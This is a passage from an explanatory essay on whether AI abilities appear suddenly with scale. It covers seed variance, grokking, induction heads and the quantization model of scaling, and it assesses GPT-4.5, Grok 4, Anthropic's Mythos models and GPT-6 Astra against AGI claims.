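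In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They used 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the models split into a group that had learned a method that worked on the longer numbers and a group that had not, with few in between.

An average can hide such a split. Suppose that failed runs score 0% and successful ones score 90%, and that the share of successful runs rises from 20% to 40% to 60% over three model sizes. The average score rises smoothly from 18% to 36% to 54%, although no model scores close to 36%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the second and third sizes. Someone who trained one model at each size might see a sudden jump or none, depending on luck.

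Zhao and colleagues found much the same pattern in their real data. The most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold, as models with only one layer never learned to add longer numbers, however wide they were. Highly successful runs first appeared in models with three layers, at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score. A chart with one run per size could therefore make a skill seem to need a much larger model than it does.

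Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure, and the two groups remained, so strict marking did not create them. This counts against the simplest version of the Stanford argument, in which every model of a given size is about equally good and only the marking creates a divide.

They found a similar split in a real language model, the 500-million-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Retraining it from scratch many times would have been too expensive, so they reset its final attention layer and its output layer to random values and trained the whole model further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs scored near zero because the model did not answer in the required format. At 10%, some runs still failed this way while others scored 25% or more. Above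 20%, all runs scored about as well as guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version consistently reached that level with only 10%.

In this experiment, much of the apparent jump in exam performance came from learning to answer multiple-choice questions at all. The same cause probably doesn't fully explain the MMLU threshold in the work of Du and colleagues, because their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format. Du and colleagues think improvement on MMLU started later because it is harder.

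The results on random seeds may not fully apply to the largest models, because most of these networks were tiny and resetting two parts of a trained model is not the same as training it again. But the results suggest caution about drawing conclusions from a single release. If a new model has a skill that its predecessor lacked, the predecessor may have been unlucky, and the larger model may only have had a better chance of learning the skill.

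### When is a new ability "emergent"?

Krakauer and colleagues object to how both sides use the word "emergence". In the study of complex systems, it means that a system has become organised in a way that allows a simpler description of it. For example, engineers can predict how water flows from a few quantities, such as pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. This kind of change doesn't have to be sudden, and a surprising test score does not show that anything inside the model has become organised in a new way.

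They list five signs of emergence and expect at least some of them in any genuine case:

- Adding more parts of the same kind produces a new internal organisation.
- The system changes rapidly to a new state, as in a phase transition.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds a small set of building blocks from which it can represent much more.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

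Researchers have to look inside the model to check for most of these. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small network that other researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. It formed an internal representation of the board, although nobody had shown it one. Krakauer and colleagues consider this suggestive but incomplete. A later study described the network's methods as a large "bag of heuristics", and only weak evidence was found that the network used the representation to choose its moves. The example also involved no increase in scale, so it provides little evidence about jumps between models of different sizes, whatever it shows about emergence.

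They also point out that a sudden gain can have an ordinary cause. A computer program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last piece, and then work perfectly. A language model also learns from an immense amount of human knowledge, so it is hard to know which of its abilities should count as surprising.

Finally, they distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is very capable at arithmetic, but it can't adapt what it does to a new kind of problem. In their view, intelligence means solving many problems with a few easily modified ideas ("more with less"). They think language models have at best shown emergent capability, though they expect many of these capabilities to exceed those of people.

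Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a model became able to do most people's jobs by combining millions of separate tricks, Krakauer and colleagues might deny that it was intelligent, but it could still be AGI under an economic definition. Their criteria are more useful for judging how many tasks a jump might affect. A model that forms a new, reusable way of representing problems could improve at many tasks together, not just the one task that another trick would help with.

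### From single skills to general ability

Strict marking and short tests explain many of the reported jumps in single skills, including those in GPT-3's arithmetic, so a sharp curve does not always mean that the model itself changed suddenly. But some abilities do appear suddenly. Some skills have thresholds that remain even with continuous scores, and two models of the same size can differ in whether they have learned a skill at all.

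None of this establishes that general ability jumps. In Wei and colleagues' list, the few-shot abilities appeared across a roughly 190-fold range of compute, from 1.3 × 10^22 operations for recognising toxic comments to 2.5 × 10^24 for Word in Context. When skills appear at such scattered points, their total rises fairly smoothly. For example, if 1,000 skills each switched on abruptly at points spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over a hundredfold increase in compute, each doubling would add about 150 of them, with no jump in general ability. Luck with random seeds should also mostly average out, unless the same luck affects many skills. In the Qwen2.5 experiments, the exam results split into groups but the overall training loss did not.

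A sudden jump in general ability would require many skills to improve together. One possible cause is a shared threshold. Du and colleagues found that all four of their harder tasks began to improve at a loss of 2.2. If most of the abilities that models still lack had a common threshold, a single scale-up could start progress on all of them. But scores on the four tasks rose gradually after that point, which suggests that models would improve broadly over a period more than they would reach human level immediately.

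The arithmetic of the ten-token answer also applies to work with many steps. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such jobs. At 99.9%, the figure is 90%. Steady gains in reliability could therefore make a model useful for many long jobs at around the same time, and AGI might seem to arrive quickly if it is defined by completed work. The effect would be weaker in practice, since a good worker notices and corrects mistakes, and jobs differ in length and difficulty. The rise from 37% to 90% also requires a tenfold reduction in errors, a large improvement that developers could measure as it happened.

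## What happens inside a network when it suddenly learns?

Bostrom's example of a sudden gain was grokking, in which a network that has been memorising examples abruptly learns the principle behind them. Researchers have since analysed a small network that did this and found that it had been building the general method for thousands of rounds of training before its test scores improved. Language models also learn some skills abruptly during training, but mostly one at a time.

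### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) with about 400,000 parameters. Many of their tasks used modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Modulo 97, the number after 96 is 0, so 95 + 5 = 3. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. It was trained on part of a table of answers and had to fill in the rest.

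In their best-known run, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It answered almost all of that half correctly within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and came close to a perfect score only after nearly a million. Someone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

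The delay depended on the amount of data. In a task about combining permutations, when the network trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the data made the typical wait 40% to 50% longer. With larger training sets, scores on training examples and new ones rose more or less together. For some operations, the network never found the pattern, even with 95% of the table.

### How one network learned to add

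In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) taught a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, training it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. They then worked out from its parameters and internal activity exactly how it got its answers.

The method treats addition as rotation. If the numbers from 0 to 112 sit evenly around a circle, adding a and b means turning by a steps and then by b more, and going past the top takes care of the modulo. The network does this with sines and cosines:

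1. It converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wrap around the circle.
2. It combines these using school trigonometry, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It adds up the results for several values of k and chooses the c with the highest total.

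The main network Nanda and colleagues studied used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One value would not have been enough, because with k = 14 alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the correct one scores 5. When they deleted these five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. Deleting everything else instead improved its performance, reducing the loss by 70%.

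Once they knew the final method, they could look for traces of it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. The first figure shows how far the rotation method has developed, and the second shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers. Training fell into three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training examples):

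| Phase | Epochs | Ordinary scores | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The five frequencies play no part |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Both stay flat | Rotation gradually replaces memorised answers |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss suddenly drops | The remains of the memorised answers disappear |

The main cause seems to be weight decay, a common training setting that steadily pulls parameters towards zero. The rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. The test loss probably dropped late because leftover memorised answers had been interfering with predictions on new examples.

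Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or something similar, but other networks grok without it. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run, and *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model that groks without it.

In grokking, therefore, the test score improved suddenly, but the method behind it took about 8,000 epochs to form. This partly supports Bostrom's description, since the network did move from memorised cases to a general principle. But the change inside the network was gradual, and Nanda and colleagues could track it only after they had taken apart the finished network. They had no way to predict when the test score would suddenly improve.

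### Does grokking happen in language models?

Grokking experiments usually repeat a small set of examples thousands of times. In pretraining, a language model is typically trained on most of its text about once, so it has much less opportunity to memorise examples before learning the general rule.

Grokking is also harder to produce outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports it for handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required starting the network with parameters much larger than usual. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points to this setup and argues that grokking has little practical relevance. Even in arithmetic, long training does not guarantee grokking. In one experiment in *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer trained for a long time reached about 98% on familiar kinds of addition and subtraction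 but stayed at 0% on held-out problems.

The main evidence that grokking occurs in large-scale pretraining comes from Li, Fan and Zhou's *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025). They studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter language model. They counted a training text as memorised once the model's loss on it had become low and stayed low. They then matched groups of memorised texts with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and science. The model memorised the texts well before it began to answer the matching questions correctly, and the delay was longer for harder material.

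OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each input through only some of its parts. Li and colleagues found that after memorisation, similar texts increasingly took similar routes through these parts. This could be a sign that the model was replacing separate memories with shared methods.

The sharp rises in Li and colleagues' charts are weaker evidence of sudden learning than they appear, because the benchmark questions were grouped by when the model began to get them consistently right. Each group's score was therefore bound to rise at around that time. More important for Bostrom's argument, different groups improved at different times. Li and colleagues call this "local" grokking and say that "global" grokking, in which the model comes to grasp most of the data at once, cannot be found in language model pretraining.

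Other work also points to separate delays for separate skills. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) found delayed generalisation for five grammatical phenomena, using pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. Grokking may become more relevant if developers run out of new text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that training much longer on the same data might then move a model from memorisation to understanding.

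### Induction heads

Language models can also learn abruptly without memorising first. The best-known case involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and makes the word that followed it, "sat", more likely to come next. This normally takes two heads in different layers. One records which token came before each token, and the other uses that record to find which token to copy.

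The rule works for any tokens, including random sequences that the model has never seen, so this one mechanism can help with many predictions. Olsson and colleagues measured the benefit by how much lower the loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens into training, it grew to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which is rare.

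Experiments on small models suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. Models with one layer can't normally form these heads, and they never showed the jump. When Olsson and colleagues changed the design so that one layer was enough, the jump appeared. Removing the heads from small, simplified models eliminated almost all of the benefit of context. For large models, the only evidence is that the heads formed at the same time as the improvement, so some other change could have caused both.

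This is the best real example of one sudden change that improves performance broadly. But it happened in every model with more than one layer, and in large models it came only 1% to 2% of the way through training. The final gap of 0.4 was about the same in models of very different sizes, so someone comparing finished models by this measure would have seen no jump from one size to the next.

### Why larger models learn some skills sooner

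In June 2026, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues linked sudden learning during training to model size in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many downloadable checkpoints from each training run. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each.

The tasks were simple ones, such as repeating a string, continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people a sentence refers to. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing varied with the seed, but larger models learned earlier on average and failed less often. All the models with 160 million or 410 million parameters learned to repeat the string, while some smaller models never did.

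To find out why a skill appeared, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after it did. They gave the later checkpoint a prompt and recorded which tokens each attention head attended to. They then ran the earlier checkpoint on the same prompt, replacing the attention patterns of up to 16 heads with the recorded ones. This recovered most of the improvement without changing anything else in the earlier model. The result looks somewhat stronger than it is, because they chose the heads that most increased the probability of the correct answer. Still, the earlier model evidently had most of what it needed but was attending to the wrong tokens.

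Further experiments on artificial tasks suggest why such patterns are hard to learn. In one task, a model predicts rows of coloured cells, where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With 512 cells in a row, the model made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the right cells, it began to learn almost immediately. Adding attention heads also helped, perhaps because each head gives the model another chance to find the right pattern.

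These results explain how a jump during training can look like a jump between model sizes. Pythia's training lasts 143,000 steps. If a skill takes a small model 200,000 steps to learn and a larger one 100,000, only the larger model will have it at the end. This gives some support to Bostrom's inference from grokking to scaling. However, Baherwani and colleagues distinguish what they saw from grokking, because the model had not already learned the training data. They also warn that their results may not apply to models with more than a billion parameters or to more sophisticated skills.

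### How many small jumps can make a smooth curve

If models learn skills abruptly, it may seem odd that their loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suggest that the smooth curve is the sum of a very large number of small jumps. They make three assumptions:

- What a model learns consists of separate skills or facts, called quanta, and it either has each one or does not.
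- Models learn the most frequently useful quanta first.
- The frequencies follow a power law, so a few quanta are useful very often and a great many are useful rarely.

Suppose each token depends on one quantum. The share of tokens that depend on the kth most common one is

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

where α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. A model with the first n quanta still does badly on tokens that depend on the others. Adding up their shares gives the loss:

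L ≈ L_min + d × n^−α / (α × ζ(α+1))

Here L_min is the loss of a model that has learned every quantum, and d is how much each quantum reduces the loss on the tokens that need it. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the model. The difference between the loss and L_min then follows a power law in model size, as in the scaling laws.

Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of about 0.083 for Pythia models. With α at that value, the formulas give these results:

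| Quanta learned | Tokens that need the latest one | Share of avoidable loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 150 | 78% |
| 100 | 1 in 1,900 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 54% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 270,000 | 44% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of quanta a model has learned removes about 17% of its remaining avoidable loss. But when a model with 1,000 quanta learns one more, that loss falls by only about 0.008%, far too little to notice.

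Michaud and colleagues confirmed that this can happen. They trained small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and the networks learned each task abruptly while the average loss fell smoothly.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. On most tokens, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes instead of at just one. Michaud and colleagues explain this by saying that most tokens depend on several quanta, but an explanation that fits both sudden and gradual improvement is hard to test. They acknowledge that it might be simpler to assume much of the learning is smooth.

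They also assume that quanta are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises this because skills build on one another, and *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence that language models learn the components of a task before the whole. This dependence could contribute to jumps, because several abilities that need the same component could appear together once a model learns it.

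### Does grokking support Bostrom's argument?

Bostrom told UnHerd that the spike comes once a network has enough neurons or examples. But in the original experiments, the same network kept training on the same examples, so those experiments provide little evidence about larger models.

Grokking does have some links to model size, though. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) describes a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and proposes that making a model larger shifts the balance towards generalising. The study is preliminary by its own description. The Pythia results are better evidence, but they concern elementary skills.

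For one late-learned skill to improve performance on nearly everything, all of the following would have to be true:

- Most of the tasks that models still fail depend on that skill.
- Models already have nearly everything else those tasks require.
- Training has not yet produced the skill, even though it is so useful.
- A larger model of the same kind would learn it, and quickly become good at using it.

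The best case that a model could learn a very useful skill late in training starts with induction heads, which show that one mechanism can help with a huge range of predictions. The patching experiment shows that a model can be missing only a small part of what it needs. A skill could come late because it is hard to learn, for example if it requires finding a few relevant details in a very long text. A skill can also be essential for work but rarely help to predict the next word, so a model could learn it late with hardly any change in its loss. Noticing that a plan made three days ago is no longer working might be an example.

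The best argument against a sudden jump to AGI is that training tends to produce the most widely useful skills first. Induction heads fit this pattern, since they form very early and even small models have them. The remaining skills are therefore likely to be narrower, or to need something that training on text does not provide. Skills also improve at different times. OLMoE got better at different kinds of questions at different points in training, and Baherwani and colleagues found that this was true even of different prompts for the same copying task.

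The case against a sudden jump to AGI seems stronger. These experiments make it quite plausible that a larger model will suddenly gain a particular skill, but they give little reason to expect most of the missing skills to arrive together. Many tasks probably depend on long-term memory storage, but developers normally fix a model's parameters after training, so scaling alone would probably not let it keep learning from experience.

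## What happened when models grew beyond GPT-4?

When Bostrom wondered what scaling GPT-4 would unlock, each GPT generation had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. As far as outsiders can tell, no developer repeated that step by the end of 2025, the period he was talking about. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. The largest run that Epoch AI could identify by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26, or 24 times as much. The models released since GPT-4 therefore mostly show the effects of smaller increases in compute than the 100-fold increase people had in mind in 2023.

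Developers seldom publish their training compute, so most of these figures are outside estimates:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 | About 3 to 10 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | About 24 times |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Probably less than GPT-4.5 | Unknown |
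| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 10^27 (an outsider's guess) | About 50 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Undisclosed, but OpenAI's largest run | Unknown |

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow estimates that it used ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and writes that OpenAI's other models since GPT-4 had all been smaller than GPT-4. The estimate relies on rough calculations of GPT-4's compute. One calculation takes 280 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 13 trillion training tokens from unconfirmed reports, and multiplies their product by 6 to get about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

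Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 used only three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch had no details of the training run, so it worked backwards from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores, using curves fitted to models with known compute. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate also can't show whether scaling worked, because the method assigns low compute to any model with disappointing scores. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch guesses that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. That fits a tenfold increase in compute better than a threefold one.

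Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. OpenAI's launch video showed only small improvements over the existing GPT-4o and worse performance than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. A month and a half later, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which from OpenAI's perspective was "a big disaster".

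But GPT-4.5 may have done about as well as expected for its size. To isolate the effect of pretraining compute, the blogger tmychow looked at eight Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so it had little time to improve its methods between them. tmychow fitted a curve relating their benchmark scores to their compute and extended it to GPT-4.5, which scored on or above the curve. On this view, GPT-4.5 looked weak because people compared it with the many improved models released since GPT-4, especially reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models.

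The Llama comparison has weaknesses. The largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, so the curve had to be extrapolated to more than six times that amount. GPT-4.5 also had newer post-training, which may have raised its scores. If it used ten times GPT-4's compute, it did worse than Epoch's curves would predict, though within their margin of error. Both analyses are compatible with a moderate gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and neither suggests that GPT-4.5 was close to a sudden leap or that pretraining had stopped working.

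### Why GPT-5 was probably a smaller run

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Then they learned to train reasoning models, and found that tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pretraining one. Epoch estimates that the new methods let developers cut pretraining compute by a factor of about ten and still get the same performance. It gives an example with round numbers:

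| Method | Pretraining | Post-training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older post-training | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| Reasoning post-training | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

With better methods, the same $2 million of post-training replaces $180 million of pretraining. Further improvement is also cheap, since tripling the post-training budget costs another $4 million, compared with another $400 million for tripling the original pretraining budget.

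These figures are illustrative, not the actual costs of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch based the factor of ten on limited data, and the factor varies between benchmarks. The example covers only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's total spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

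Savings of this kind can't last long. Epoch cites an estimate that developers were able to increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, spending of $2 million grows to $20 million after four months and $200 million after eight, matching the original pretraining budget. Epoch therefore expected this growth to slow within about a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would be a larger training run than GPT-4.5.

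OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, or a much larger one. Epoch thinks it didn't because this would have taken too many experiments, too much specially prepared data and too much time, while Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve its users. A training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would have required about 800,000 of the standard H100 chips for months.

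GPT-5 also had a poor reception. Marcus, a longstanding critic of scaling, wrote that the dominant reaction was "major disappointment". GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks, such as coding, but expectations had been very high, partly because of the name. OpenAI had not scaled up pretraining to make GPT-5, so it was a mistake for some people to take its reception as evidence that scaling had failed.

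Grok 4, which used 24 times GPT-4's compute, is a better test of scale. According to Transformer, it had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not consider it much better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn of CSET, the Georgetown policy centre, said xAI had tried to "brute force their way to a result". If other developers had better training methods, Grok 4's extra compute may have mostly made up for the difference. Either way, Grok 4 was not AGI and had no clear lead over other models.

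### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models

Developers returned to larger models in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to a group of organisations that defend important software, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic wrote in the system card, a document describing the model and its risks, that the model's gains over earlier models were larger than the previous trend.

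Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* tries to measure the jump. Anthropic had charted its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, using internal as well as public benchmarks. The chart shows Claude Opus 4.6 at about 153 in February and Mythos Preview at about 161 two months later. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year, so 8 points is about six months of progress. The title's figure of over eight months comes from Anthropic's steepest estimate of the change in trend. Outsiders can't check the scores against Epoch's public index, and Anthropic may have trained its models with its internal benchmarks in mind.

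It is unclear how much of the jump came from scale. Anthropic credited human research and kept the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed from the company's overall supply of compute that it had used about 10^27 operations to train the model. Leaked material described a new tier of models, called Capybara, that was larger than Anthropic's Opus models. The leak's claim about size is a rumour, as are the figures of around 10 trillion parameters that circulate online for the largest models of 2026.

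Claude Opus 4.7 offers some evidence that Mythos Preview rose above the old trend because of its size. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and Opus was back on the old trend. If Mythos had improved mainly because of better methods, Anthropic would probably have wanted to use them in Opus too, though it may not have had time.

In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards that pass questions on some dangerous subjects to a weaker model. Approved users can use Mythos 5, which is the same model with some of these safeguards removed. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 finished a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger, at less than half the price. It didn't give the size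 or training compute of either model, and the lower price could be due to a smaller model, cheaper hardware or a smaller profit margin.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company said it had trained Astra in its largest run yet, with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Epoch therefore seems to have correctly predicted that GPT-6 would be trained in a larger run than GPT-4.5.

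OpenAI did not publish how much compute it used, but a rough estimate is possible from the number of chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second. If OpenAI had run 100,000 of them for 100 days at a third of full speed, the total would be about 3 × 10^26 operations, or 14 times GPT-4's compute. Newer chips are several times faster, so the true figure could be more than 10^27.

Scale was not the only change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without separating their effects. Some scores rose enormously compared with those of OpenAI's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and others barely changed:

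| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games with no instructions | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work on a computer | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | Attacks using recent software flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 94.6% | 96.0% |
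| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | Life sciences | 59.9% | 60.3% |

GPQA Diamond had little room left for improvement, but that does not explain the tiny gains on software engineering and life sciences. One would expect this pattern if skills improve at different times.

Whether Astra was a jump in general ability depends on how one combines the tests. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis averages many of them in its Intelligence Index. On the version that OpenAI quoted at launch, Astra scored 61.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol 60.9, a negligible difference. Six days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported results from a revised index with a different scale. Astra scored 53 on that version, 6 points more than Sol and the same as an existing model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

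### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a press account quoted by the technology writer Siegler. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI did not officially call Astra AGI.

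Brockman's main evidence was Astra's ability to operate a computer, often faster than a person, and its score on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI also published new mathematics. Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered this limit to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the ARC-AGI-3 test, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test consists of games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. R&D World reported that the best model scored 0.5% when the test was new, earlier in 2026. ARC Prize later reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra solved nearly everything and needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called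 this a "step-function change" in what leading models can do.

But the 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software around the model. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that OpenAI declared an AGI era based on the wrong number.

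That criticism is only partly fair. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so letting a model do the same doesn't seem like cheating. But OpenAI mentions the special harness only for Astra in its notes, so a rise from 7.8% to 62.7% is probably the better comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2% before Astra came out, which makes the jump smaller still.

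ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress but did not claim that it is AGI. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra's 62.7% falls short of that. When it launched the test, ARC Prize also said that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of what people learn to do.

OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Independent results on work tasks are mixed. Artificial Analysis found that Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, perhaps because it stopped sooner, taking 24 turns per task instead of 45. Astra did better than Sol on simulated projects that would last several weeks. These results compare models with one another, so they do not show whether Astra outperforms people.

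GPT-5 is the latest model for which Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores under their definition of AGI. Its most serious gap was long-term memory storage. OpenAI has since given Astra a way to keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier work. This should help it finish long projects, but it is closer to keeping records than to learning a skill.

Several experts were unconvinced. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if Astra could do everything an eight-year-old can. He added that OpenAI has a reason to announce AGI because it needs to keep raising money. Rebecca Johnson, of the University of Sydney, said no definition of AGI was stable enough to support the claim. Marcus, though very critical of GPT-5, wrote that multiple reports suggested Astra was "a genuine advance" (quoted by gleem in *On Progress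 Toward AGI*).

A particular ability can improve quickly. ARC Prize had expected people to remain better than AI at learning efficiently in new situations, but on its own games that gap closed within months. The public evidence doesn't show that Astra matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

### How much further can scaling go?

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that developers would probably be able to carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, the same increase as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch looked at four physical limits:

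| Limit | Likely supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays in computation | Not applicable | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

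The last limit exists because some training steps must wait for others to finish, no matter how many chips a developer has. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips.

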